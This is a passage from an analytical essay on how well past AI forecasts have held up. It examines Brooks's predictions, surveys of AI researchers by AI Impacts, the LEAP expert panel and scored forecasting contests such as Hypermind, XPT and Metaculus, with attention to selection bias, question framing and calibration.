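He was stricter about his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he didn't accept that it refuted him, because people help the cars remotely and the cars are more limited than human drivers in where they stop. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing". If remote help is acceptable in 50 cities, it should be acceptable in one, which leaves only the stopping places in his favour. His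 strict reading is defensible, but forecasters shouldn't be the ones to interpret their own predictions.

"No earlier than" predictions are also lenient, since "no earlier than 2028" is right whether the event happens in 2028 or in 2128. Brooks admits that his dates for people on Mars now look wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong". His record therefore shows that he rarely set a date too late, but it is much less useful for judging how close his dates were.

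Brooks thinks people go wrong by assuming that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. This would explain much of the public record. Many of the late promises were about cars, hospitals and robots, while many of the denials that failed quickly were about things a program can do on its own, such as writing a proof. But these are well-known cases, so the contrast may be weaker in a broader sample.

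### Lists made almost entirely of promises

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 44 statements by 30 people, six of them by Elon Musk. It counts 42 as too optimistic and two as too pessimistic. Each entry needed a named and notable speaker, a deadline that had passed by 28 August 2026, and a published assessment of how the claim turned out.

These rules exclude most failed denials. A promise fails when its deadline passes, but a dated denial fails when a machine succeeds, often years before the deadline. Even if Waymo has already refuted Brooks's taxi prediction, the list can't include it until 2032. The list also can't include LeCun's claim that language models would never learn what happens to an object on a moving table, because "never" has no deadline.

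The few sceptics on the list are doubtful cases. According to one entry, Brooks predicted that the deep-learning era would end by 2020, but he predicted only that the popular press would start running stories saying it was over. The list also includes Levy for supposedly losing later extensions of his bet, but by his own account he made only one other bet and won it. If he had lost one, he would count as a third pessimist.

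Smaller collections also consist mainly of promises. AI Forecast Ledger logs the "loudest" predictions, and the five that had been settled as of September 2026 were all promises. One had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* found that forecasts about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot of progress.

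By contrast, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and many of those were denials. Most spectacular things don't happen in any given year, so anyone who predicts that they won't will usually be right. His score doesn't make him a better forecaster than the people on Keenable's list, because he was answering different questions from theirs.

### Always twenty years away

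In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each forecast to a single date and counted the years until that date. Of the 62 forecasts they labelled "expert", 21 were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the work seem relevant now but won't embarrass the forecaster before retirement. They found no support for another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just before they die.

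The comparison between experts and others was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet column recorded how people had reached their forecasts, not whether they were experts. Some people, including Brooks and Good, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by profession, 36% still put strong AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among AGI researchers and 27% among other AI researchers.

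Forecasters can keep predicting human-level AI in twenty years without forecasting badly. Someone who thinks it has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year should give a median date twenty years ahead. If it hasn't arrived a year later and they still believe in the 3.4%, their median will still be twenty years ahead. Most of the forecasts also came from different people, so they aren't revisions of earlier ones.

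### Who gets into the record

The 95 forecasts are not a random sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a later version of the collection came from the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

People who expect AI soon also have more reason to say so. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in different decades. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others will probably write about something else. Even explicit denials can go unrecorded. The entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but an early version of the collection recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil and not by Kapor. Comparing public statements with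 surveys, AI Impacts very roughly estimated that such effects make the median predicted date less than a decade too early.

Other effects make denials look less accurate than they are. People rarely retell cases where a machine failed to do something, as predicted, and vague denials, such as the claim that AI will never "really" understand, aren't counted.

A denial with a deadline can fail early but can't succeed until the deadline passes, so counting only settled cases can make denials look less reliable than they are. Suppose that in January 2020 a hundred people each deny that a different milestone will be reached by the end of 2029. Thirty of them will turn out to be wrong, three each year. At the end of 2025, 18 denials have failed and none has succeeded, because the other 82 still have four years to run. Anyone who counts only settled cases will find nothing but failures, although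 70 of the hundred people will be right. Counting the 82 as successes would also be wrong, because 12 of them will still fail.

A fair sample of forecasts would come from a survey rather than from famous remarks. Researchers would choose milestones, deadlines and resolution criteria, then ask a broad group of people how likely each milestone is to be met by its deadline. They would keep every answer, from enthusiasts and from people who expect nothing to happen. After all the deadlines had passed, someone other than the forecasters would judge the results. The analysis would count one person's repeated promises about self-driving cars as little more than a single mistake.

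For older claims, a historian could choose journals and newspapers in advance and collect every dated claim about AI from them, both promises and denials. This would still miss people who never wrote anything down. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how reliable its forecasters are, and this search would at least add some.

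## Repeated surveys and panels of experts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run surveys that avoid most of these selection problems. It asked AI researchers largely the same questions about the same milestones in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the respondents included people who would never have made a public prediction.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Its 2016 survey had 352 respondents and its 2022 survey had 738, all drawn from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 respondents from six venues for the 2023 survey. The 2024 survey had 1,580, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

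Of those invited in 2023, 15% took part, down from 21% in 2016. That is low, though AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a larger survey of AI researchers with a response rate of 4%. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views about AI, and they offered $50. They looked for signs that respondents were unusual and found nothing large. Sarma and colleagues still warn that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their own field.

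### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts asks half its respondents how many years it will be until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Analysts then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and average the curves year by year. If one person gives a 70% chance by 2040 and another 10%, the average is 40%. The published date is the year the average curve reaches 50%. If respondents are unbiased, the averaged probability for a fixed year should therefore follow the martingale rule, but the published date need not.

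In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment. For example, a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view of somebody who thinks a milestone may never arrive. When respondents wrote "never" in 2023, Grace and colleagues recorded the answer as 100 million years.

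Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined the curves differently. They took the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that define a gamma curve, which gives extreme answers less influence. This hardly matters for HLMI, since the 2016 answers give 2058 by their method and 2061 by the original one. It matters more for some other questions, such as when AI will write a New York Times bestseller. Their method gives 2059 on the 2016 answers, but the median among people whom AI Impacts had asked directly for a year was 2046. The 13-year gap between these two reasonable readings of one survey is as large as the gap between the HLMI dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

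### What the wording does

People who give probabilities for fixed years predict later dates than people who give years for fixed probabilities. In 2023 the first group put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which group is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

The gap between HLMI and the full automation of labour is even larger, and it appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the other question had first considered when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named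 a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. (The most common type of job they named was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers.)

Round numbers are another sign that many answers are rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labour. In the 2022 survey, the median was exactly five years for 16 of the 32 milestones and exactly ten years for six more.

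A framing effect that stays the same from one survey to the next cancels out when one forecast date is subtracted from the other, so it needn't distort the measured revision. But respondents whose answers can shift by 17 years with the form of a question probably don't have a worked-out forecast, and their answers may also change between surveys for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Thirteen years, forty-eight years and one year

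Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The 32 milestones included in both surveys moved one year earlier on average: 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

These changes are more consistent when measured as proportions of the time remaining. The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023, or by 37%. The wait for the full automation of labour fell from 142 years to 93, or by 35%. Most milestones were less than ten years away. If one was eight years away in 2022, and its date moved a year earlier while a year passed, the wait fell to six years, or by a quarter. Measured this way, the milestones still moved less, but the difference was much smaller than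 a factor of 48.

*2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) reports that the expected wait for HLMI had shortened by about eight years since 2016. Six of those eight years were due to time passing, and the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059 (AI Impacts later corrected the second figure to 2060).

The change also looks smaller as a probability. The averaged curve from the 2022 survey reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points passes through 33% in 2047, and the real curve was probably a little higher there because such curves flatten as they rise. The researchers as a group therefore raised the chance they gave HLMI by 2047 from at least a third to a half. That is a substantial revision, but not the complete change of mind that "13 years in one year" suggests. The date at which they gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

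### New people or new opinions

The averages in different years come mostly from different people, so an average can change because newcomers think differently, even if nobody changes their mind. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reports that only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half the respondents had entered their area since the first survey.

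The change in who was surveyed probably doesn't explain the shift to earlier dates in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. They also found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did, but even a 20-percentage-point rise in their share would have moved the group's date by only about two years. And even the 2023 respondents who were given the question wording that produced later dates expected HLMI sooner than the whole 2022 sample had.

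The best way to tell whether opinions have changed, rather than just the respondents, is to ask the same people twice. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people from the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers about HLMI and 41 to earlier answers about milestones. When these people were asked about HLMI in the 2016 wording, the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the expected wait from 46 years to 57. With so few people, the change wasn't statistically significant.

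Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample of 296 researchers, using an easier definition of the milestone than in 2016. Machines only had to outdo the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The new sample's date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample. If researchers' outlook had stayed the same, the easier milestone should have had an earlier date. The date was not earlier, which fits the matched group's shift towards later dates, though neither result is strong.

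The fresh sample was more optimistic about narrower milestones, giving earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18. The date for the bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for a strong result in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues had set a higher bar in these questions by asking when somebody would publicly achieve the milestone rather than when it would be feasible. That change could explain later dates but not earlier ones. Researchers therefore seem to have become more hopeful about language and mathematics, while their date for HLMI stayed the same or moved later.

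### Grading the 2016 milestones

By early 2023 enough time had passed to grade some of the 2016 forecasts. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. The researchers' probabilities had implied about nine. AI had done better than they expected at writing text and code, and worse at games and robotics. For instance, it could write simple Python programs, but it couldn't fold laundry as well as people or beat the best human players at Angry Birds.

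Levermore gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Levermore recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and it rose to 0.27. It rose to 0.29 when he assumed they had expected milestones to arrive 1.5 times as fast. By this measure, the researchers had got the overall pace about right.

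They were much less successful at telling the milestones apart. Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that they knew which areas would move fastest. A fairer comparison is someone who had their general sense of pace but no idea which tasks were easier, and who therefore gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance. That person would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers. (Levermore's method was a little harsh on them, because it rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%.)

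Alexander also concluded that the 2016 group had been about right, predicting six milestones too early and six too late. His list of achievements differs from Levermore's only in including a good high-school history essay. He is inconsistent, however, because he credits AI with transcribing speech as well as a person and building a new view of a scene from a video when he grades the 2016 survey, but with neither when he grades the 2022 survey. Zhang and colleagues count a DeepMind program called Agent57 as having passed the Atari games milestone in 2020, which neither Levermore nor Alexander accepts. "Feasible" is a poor resolution criterion because an outsider can't tell what a lab could have done within a year.

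Both graders also used only the answers of people whom AI Impacts had asked to name years, and these tend to be earlier than other respondents' answers. For the Atari milestone, their median answer was 2026, while Zhang and colleagues put the date in late 2033. If the graders had included everyone, the 2016 researchers' forecasts would probably have looked too late.

How accurate the forecasts look also depends on when they are graded. Zhang and colleagues counted two milestones reached by the start of 2022, when the 2016 answers implied about four, a difference that chance could easily explain. ChatGPT then helped bring the total level with the forecasts. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2066 for AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and AI was proving such theorems in 2026, forty years earlier. But they had also given the milestone a 10% chance of arriving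 within ten years.

### Why the 2022 answers did so badly

Alexander judges the 2022 survey harshly because nine milestones had arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. Some had already been reached when the survey went out. For example, the program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the survey's median forecast for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027.

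ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey, though the median forecasts for them had been between four and ten years. The researchers may have taken the other questions for trick questions, but that would not explain these five forecasts.

The score of nine early and none late makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached are also closer to one mistake than to five, since they all depended on how well a single product worked. The remaining errors are still bad. Researchers believed that AI had yet to win at poker three years after it had, which shows that they were not closely following news outside their own specialty.

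Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds suitable for the difficulty of a task, whatever the year. Someone who thinks "five years" sounds right for a fairly hard problem will say 2021 in 2016 and 2027 in 2022. Dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys if everyone did this, and not at all if everyone stuck to their original dates. The median change was a delay of three years, and 27 of the 32 dates moved later.

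The large number of answers at exactly five years supports his explanation. But some of this movement was justified, because forecasters should usually move their median date later when years pass without a milestone being reached. This doesn't justify the change for poker, where the date shifted later by eight years even though AI had already reached the milestone.

### A famous problem by 2054

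In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, and they answered 27 years, or about 2050. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years earlier. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054.

OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to one of the million-dollar problems 21 months later, so the forecast date was about 28 years too late. That date had also moved slightly later since 2023, although Todd may have calculated it differently from Grace and colleagues. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had announced o1, a reasoning model that did much better at competition mathematics than earlier models.

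Someone whose median date is 2054 might still give the next two years a 5% chance, so the median alone isn't enough to judge how surprised the researchers should have been. The later date for mathematics was probably not part of a general shift toward later dates, because the December 2024 survey covered many other subjects and AI Impacts' title for the results includes the words "sooner than we thought".

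### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. Each month it puts new questions to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. They give probabilities and explain their reasoning in writing. Because the same people stay on the panel, the institute can track how each person's views change.

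*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel's first results, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which the median shows.

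The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time in the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The question was how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves. Over about nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

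Some individual answers changed much more than these small rises suggest. About 15% of participants moved up by more than a full level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The same news shouldn't push so many people so far in opposite directions, so some of them probably answered a vague question differently on a different day.

The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, and named 2050 as the median year if that happened. Counting the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100, the year by which agreement is as likely as not is closer to 2057.

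### Forecasts that aged quickly

AI progress exceeded several of the panel's forecasts within months. Todd, a panel member, made his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026, but AI had passed his figure by the end of 2025. Most members had expected even slower progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the panel. AI reached 53% a year before that date.

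In the eighth wave, the institute asked how long the time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, more than seven months before the end of 2026.

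These misses are far from independent, because they all came from better language models. The panel did better on things that change more slowly. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there have been none. The panel's median forecast for the share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 was 4%, and the actual share was 5.7%. Like the 2016 survey's respondents, the panel seems to have expected progress on computer-based tasks to be slower than it was, but not to have been clearly wrong about the wider world.

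### A share of the panel is not a probability

The institute corrected its account of one LEAP question, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It first reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance, but it had asked them what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario as the best match once 2030 was over. Someone sure that 28% of members will choose "slow" should answer 28%, even if they think "slow" has almost no chance of being the most popular choice.

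*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that such presentation makes the wording especially important. It cites an earlier survey by the same institute, in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When asked for odds of one in some number, and given examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, they gave a median answer about 750,000 times lower. Extinction is an extreme case, since few people can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a thousand. The scenario question has a more ordinary problem, in that readers who compare its uncorrected figure with a later, correctly described one could mistake the difference for a change of mind.

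### Too few revisions to test

AI Impacts has asked often enough to show two revisions for each of its main questions:

| Date for | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 1 year earlier | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labour | 26 years later | 48 years earlier |
| 32 milestones | 3 years later (median) | 1 year earlier (average) |

The first column doesn't help to predict the second, as it should if researchers had serial bias. The dates for full automation and most of the milestones reversed direction, and the HLMI date had barely moved before its big jump. Older surveys don't show steady movement towards earlier dates either. Zhang and colleagues found 19 surveys about human-level AI going back to 1972, and the dates in them had moved later since 2016.

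However, this is weak evidence against serial bias, partly because the first interval was five times as long as the second. The same events, especially ChatGPT, also influenced all 34 dates in the table, so they amount to little more than one pair of revisions. Even if most dates moved earlier again in the 2024 survey, two moves in the same direction would happen by chance about half the time.

An analyst with the individual answers from all four surveys could improve on this table by using the fitted curves, which give a probability for any calendar year. Comparing the probability each group gave to HLMI by 2040, for example, would avoid the problems with median dates. But this would still yield only three revisions, and the respondents were mostly different each time.

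LEAP is better suited to the test because it can ask its hundreds of members again. A third round of the question about 2040 would provide a pair of revisions for each member. Careless answers could still hide a real bias. Suppose a member's considered view stays at level 8, but they happen to answer 9 in the second round. Their answer rises and then falls, and if everyone's changes were of this kind, the regression slope would be about −0.5. A panel that truly underreacts, with a slope of +0.5, could therefore appear unbiased if enough of its movement is noise. The institute could measure the noise by asking some members the same question again within a week or two, before much has happened.

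## Forecasting contests scored against outcomes

In a forecasting contest, the organisers ask people to predict something that can be checked later, such as the best score on a benchmark on a given day, and then pay or rank them by accuracy. This avoids the main problem with grading the AI Impacts surveys, where two careful people could disagree about whether a milestone had become feasible. Four contests that covered AI now have enough outcomes to score.

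### A record on the closing day

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other two tested how well programs recognise actions in video clips and objects in pictures altered to fool them.

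| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video clips | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. With four independent questions, an unbiased forecaster would miss two or more about 5% of the time. But both benchmarks test the same kind of model, so the two misses may not be independent. If MATH and MMLU count as one question, the forecasters missed one of three, and an unbiased forecaster would miss at least that many 27% of the time. The size of the MATH error is more worrying than the number of misses. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

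The forecasters were also a little unlucky. Google published its result for Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the record at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. However, the forecasters expected only 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025, so a delay would have helped them for one year at most.

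Low pay doesn't explain the error, although the average prize was only about $20 per question. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave roughly a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by then, but Minerva passed 50% about four years early. Steinhardt himself had been surprised in 2021 by how high Hypermind's forecasts for MATH were.

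### Steinhardt enters his own contest

After the first round, Steinhardt urged other researchers to register forecasts. In July 2022 he published his own in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, after an hour's discussion with his research group. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the scores a year later. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. His median was therefore slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU, which is consistent with good calibration.

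He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data and that the next record-holder might train on less mathematical text than Minerva had. These omissions biased his forecast in opposite directions, so his good result on MATH may be partly due to luck.

The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than he did. Their range for MATH contained the result, but the MMLU score was again far outside their range. When Steinhardt published his forecasts, Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%, and he pointed out that combining two existing models should already give 74.2%. The forecasters could therefore have known then that their figure was too low.

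A participant suggested in a comment on Steinhardt's article that Hypermind's traders were less informed, and that seeing the current record had probably lowered their forecasts. The participant had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Someone at OpenAI may therefore have known part of the answer while outsiders were still forecasting it, and the people with the best information weren't free to use it.

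Sarma and colleagues conclude from these results that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The claim about superforecasters is well supported, but the claim about researchers rests largely on one researcher and two questions, and he was comparing a careful written forecast with his informal expectations from the year before. Steinhardt suggests that the effort of writing down a number, with a little money at stake, explains part of the improvement. He also thinks that researchers who volunteer forecasts may be better at it than those who don't.

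### Superforecasters and experts in the same tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, in which participants had an incentive to improve other people's forecasts as well as their own.

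By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
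| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these results 9.7% on average and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised.

Steinhardt reports that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about that time. He thinks they had overlooked this result or had run out of time. Later, one participant cited the large miss in Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters then raised their forecasts, but not by enough. This looks like underreaction, although a single pair of forecasts about one benchmark can't establish it.

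On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

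In these examples, the experts always expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from optimism about their own field rather than from knowing more about it. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Four misses or one

How badly did the superforecasters do on AI? If the four results were independent, we can multiply the probabilities:

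0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 0.003%, or one chance in 32,000. The same calculation for the experts gives 0.2%, or one in 500.

If all four results depended on how fast language models improved, and AI reached the other three scores whenever it won Olympiad gold, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. It couldn't be any higher, because four things can't all happen more often than the least likely of them.

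The right figure is probably between the one for full independence and the maximum. For example, suppose the superforecasters gave a 25% chance to a fast world and thought that none of the four results could happen in a slow one. Each result's probability in the fast world would then be four times their overall forecast for it: 37.2%, 28.8%, 80.4% and 9.2%. If the results are independent within the fast world, the chance of all four there is 0.8%, and the overall chance is a quarter of that, 0.2%. This is 64 times the figure for full independence, but less than a tenth of the maximum.

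How much more we should trust the experts also depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the experts gave the combined outcome 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If a single cause explains all four, the ratio is less than four.

There is direct evidence that the underestimates had a common cause. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament participants' forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending on training AI to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts, pooled across fields, expected 6% to 20%. Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over three years, spending would grow by 37% at the superforecasters' highest rate and more than double at Epoch's lowest. Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch did. A forecaster who makes both mistakes will probably underestimate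 scores on every benchmark that language models can attempt.

The four misses are therefore good evidence that the superforecasters misjudged AI in 2022. They are much weaker evidence that superforecasters generally resist predicting rapid progress, especially since the same people expected too much of climate technology.

### How simple rules compared

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed nothing would change and one that was a trend baseline. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either, though they easily beat educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend baseline.

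The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH, where the record score was about 7% when the tournament began in June 2022, 50.3% by the end of that month and 69.6% a year later.

A trend baseline isn't always better for a new benchmark. A straight line from MATH's 6.9% in March 2021 to Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022 would have reached 85% by June 2023, about 15 points too high. A line drawn a week before Minerva came out would have been far too low. The tournament's result is a good reason to ask forecasters why they depart from a trend, but someone still has to decide which trend to use as the baseline.

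### Errors that cancelled

In 2019, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts for Metaculus's AI Progress Tournament. The questions covered outcomes from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the site's combined forecast as it stood when each question closed.

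For each question, Prieto noted the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. They were spread evenly overall because errors in different categories cancelled out, as the Federal Reserve's errors in recessions and expansions had done. The forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

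This might mean that AI improves faster on tests than in its wider effects. Prieto is cautious about that reading, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. Several computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers over six months depends on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

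Accuracy was poor overall. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely would get zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type, and about 30% scored below zero. The forecasters erred in both directions and were also overconfident. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas only a fifth of such outcomes would fall that low if the forecasts were well calibrated.

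More forecasters didn't help, perhaps because each question already had at least 25. Nor did accuracy fall on questions that looked further ahead.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast the following year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. They mostly came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter, and most said they had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, making the group far more optimistic than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

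| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
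| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

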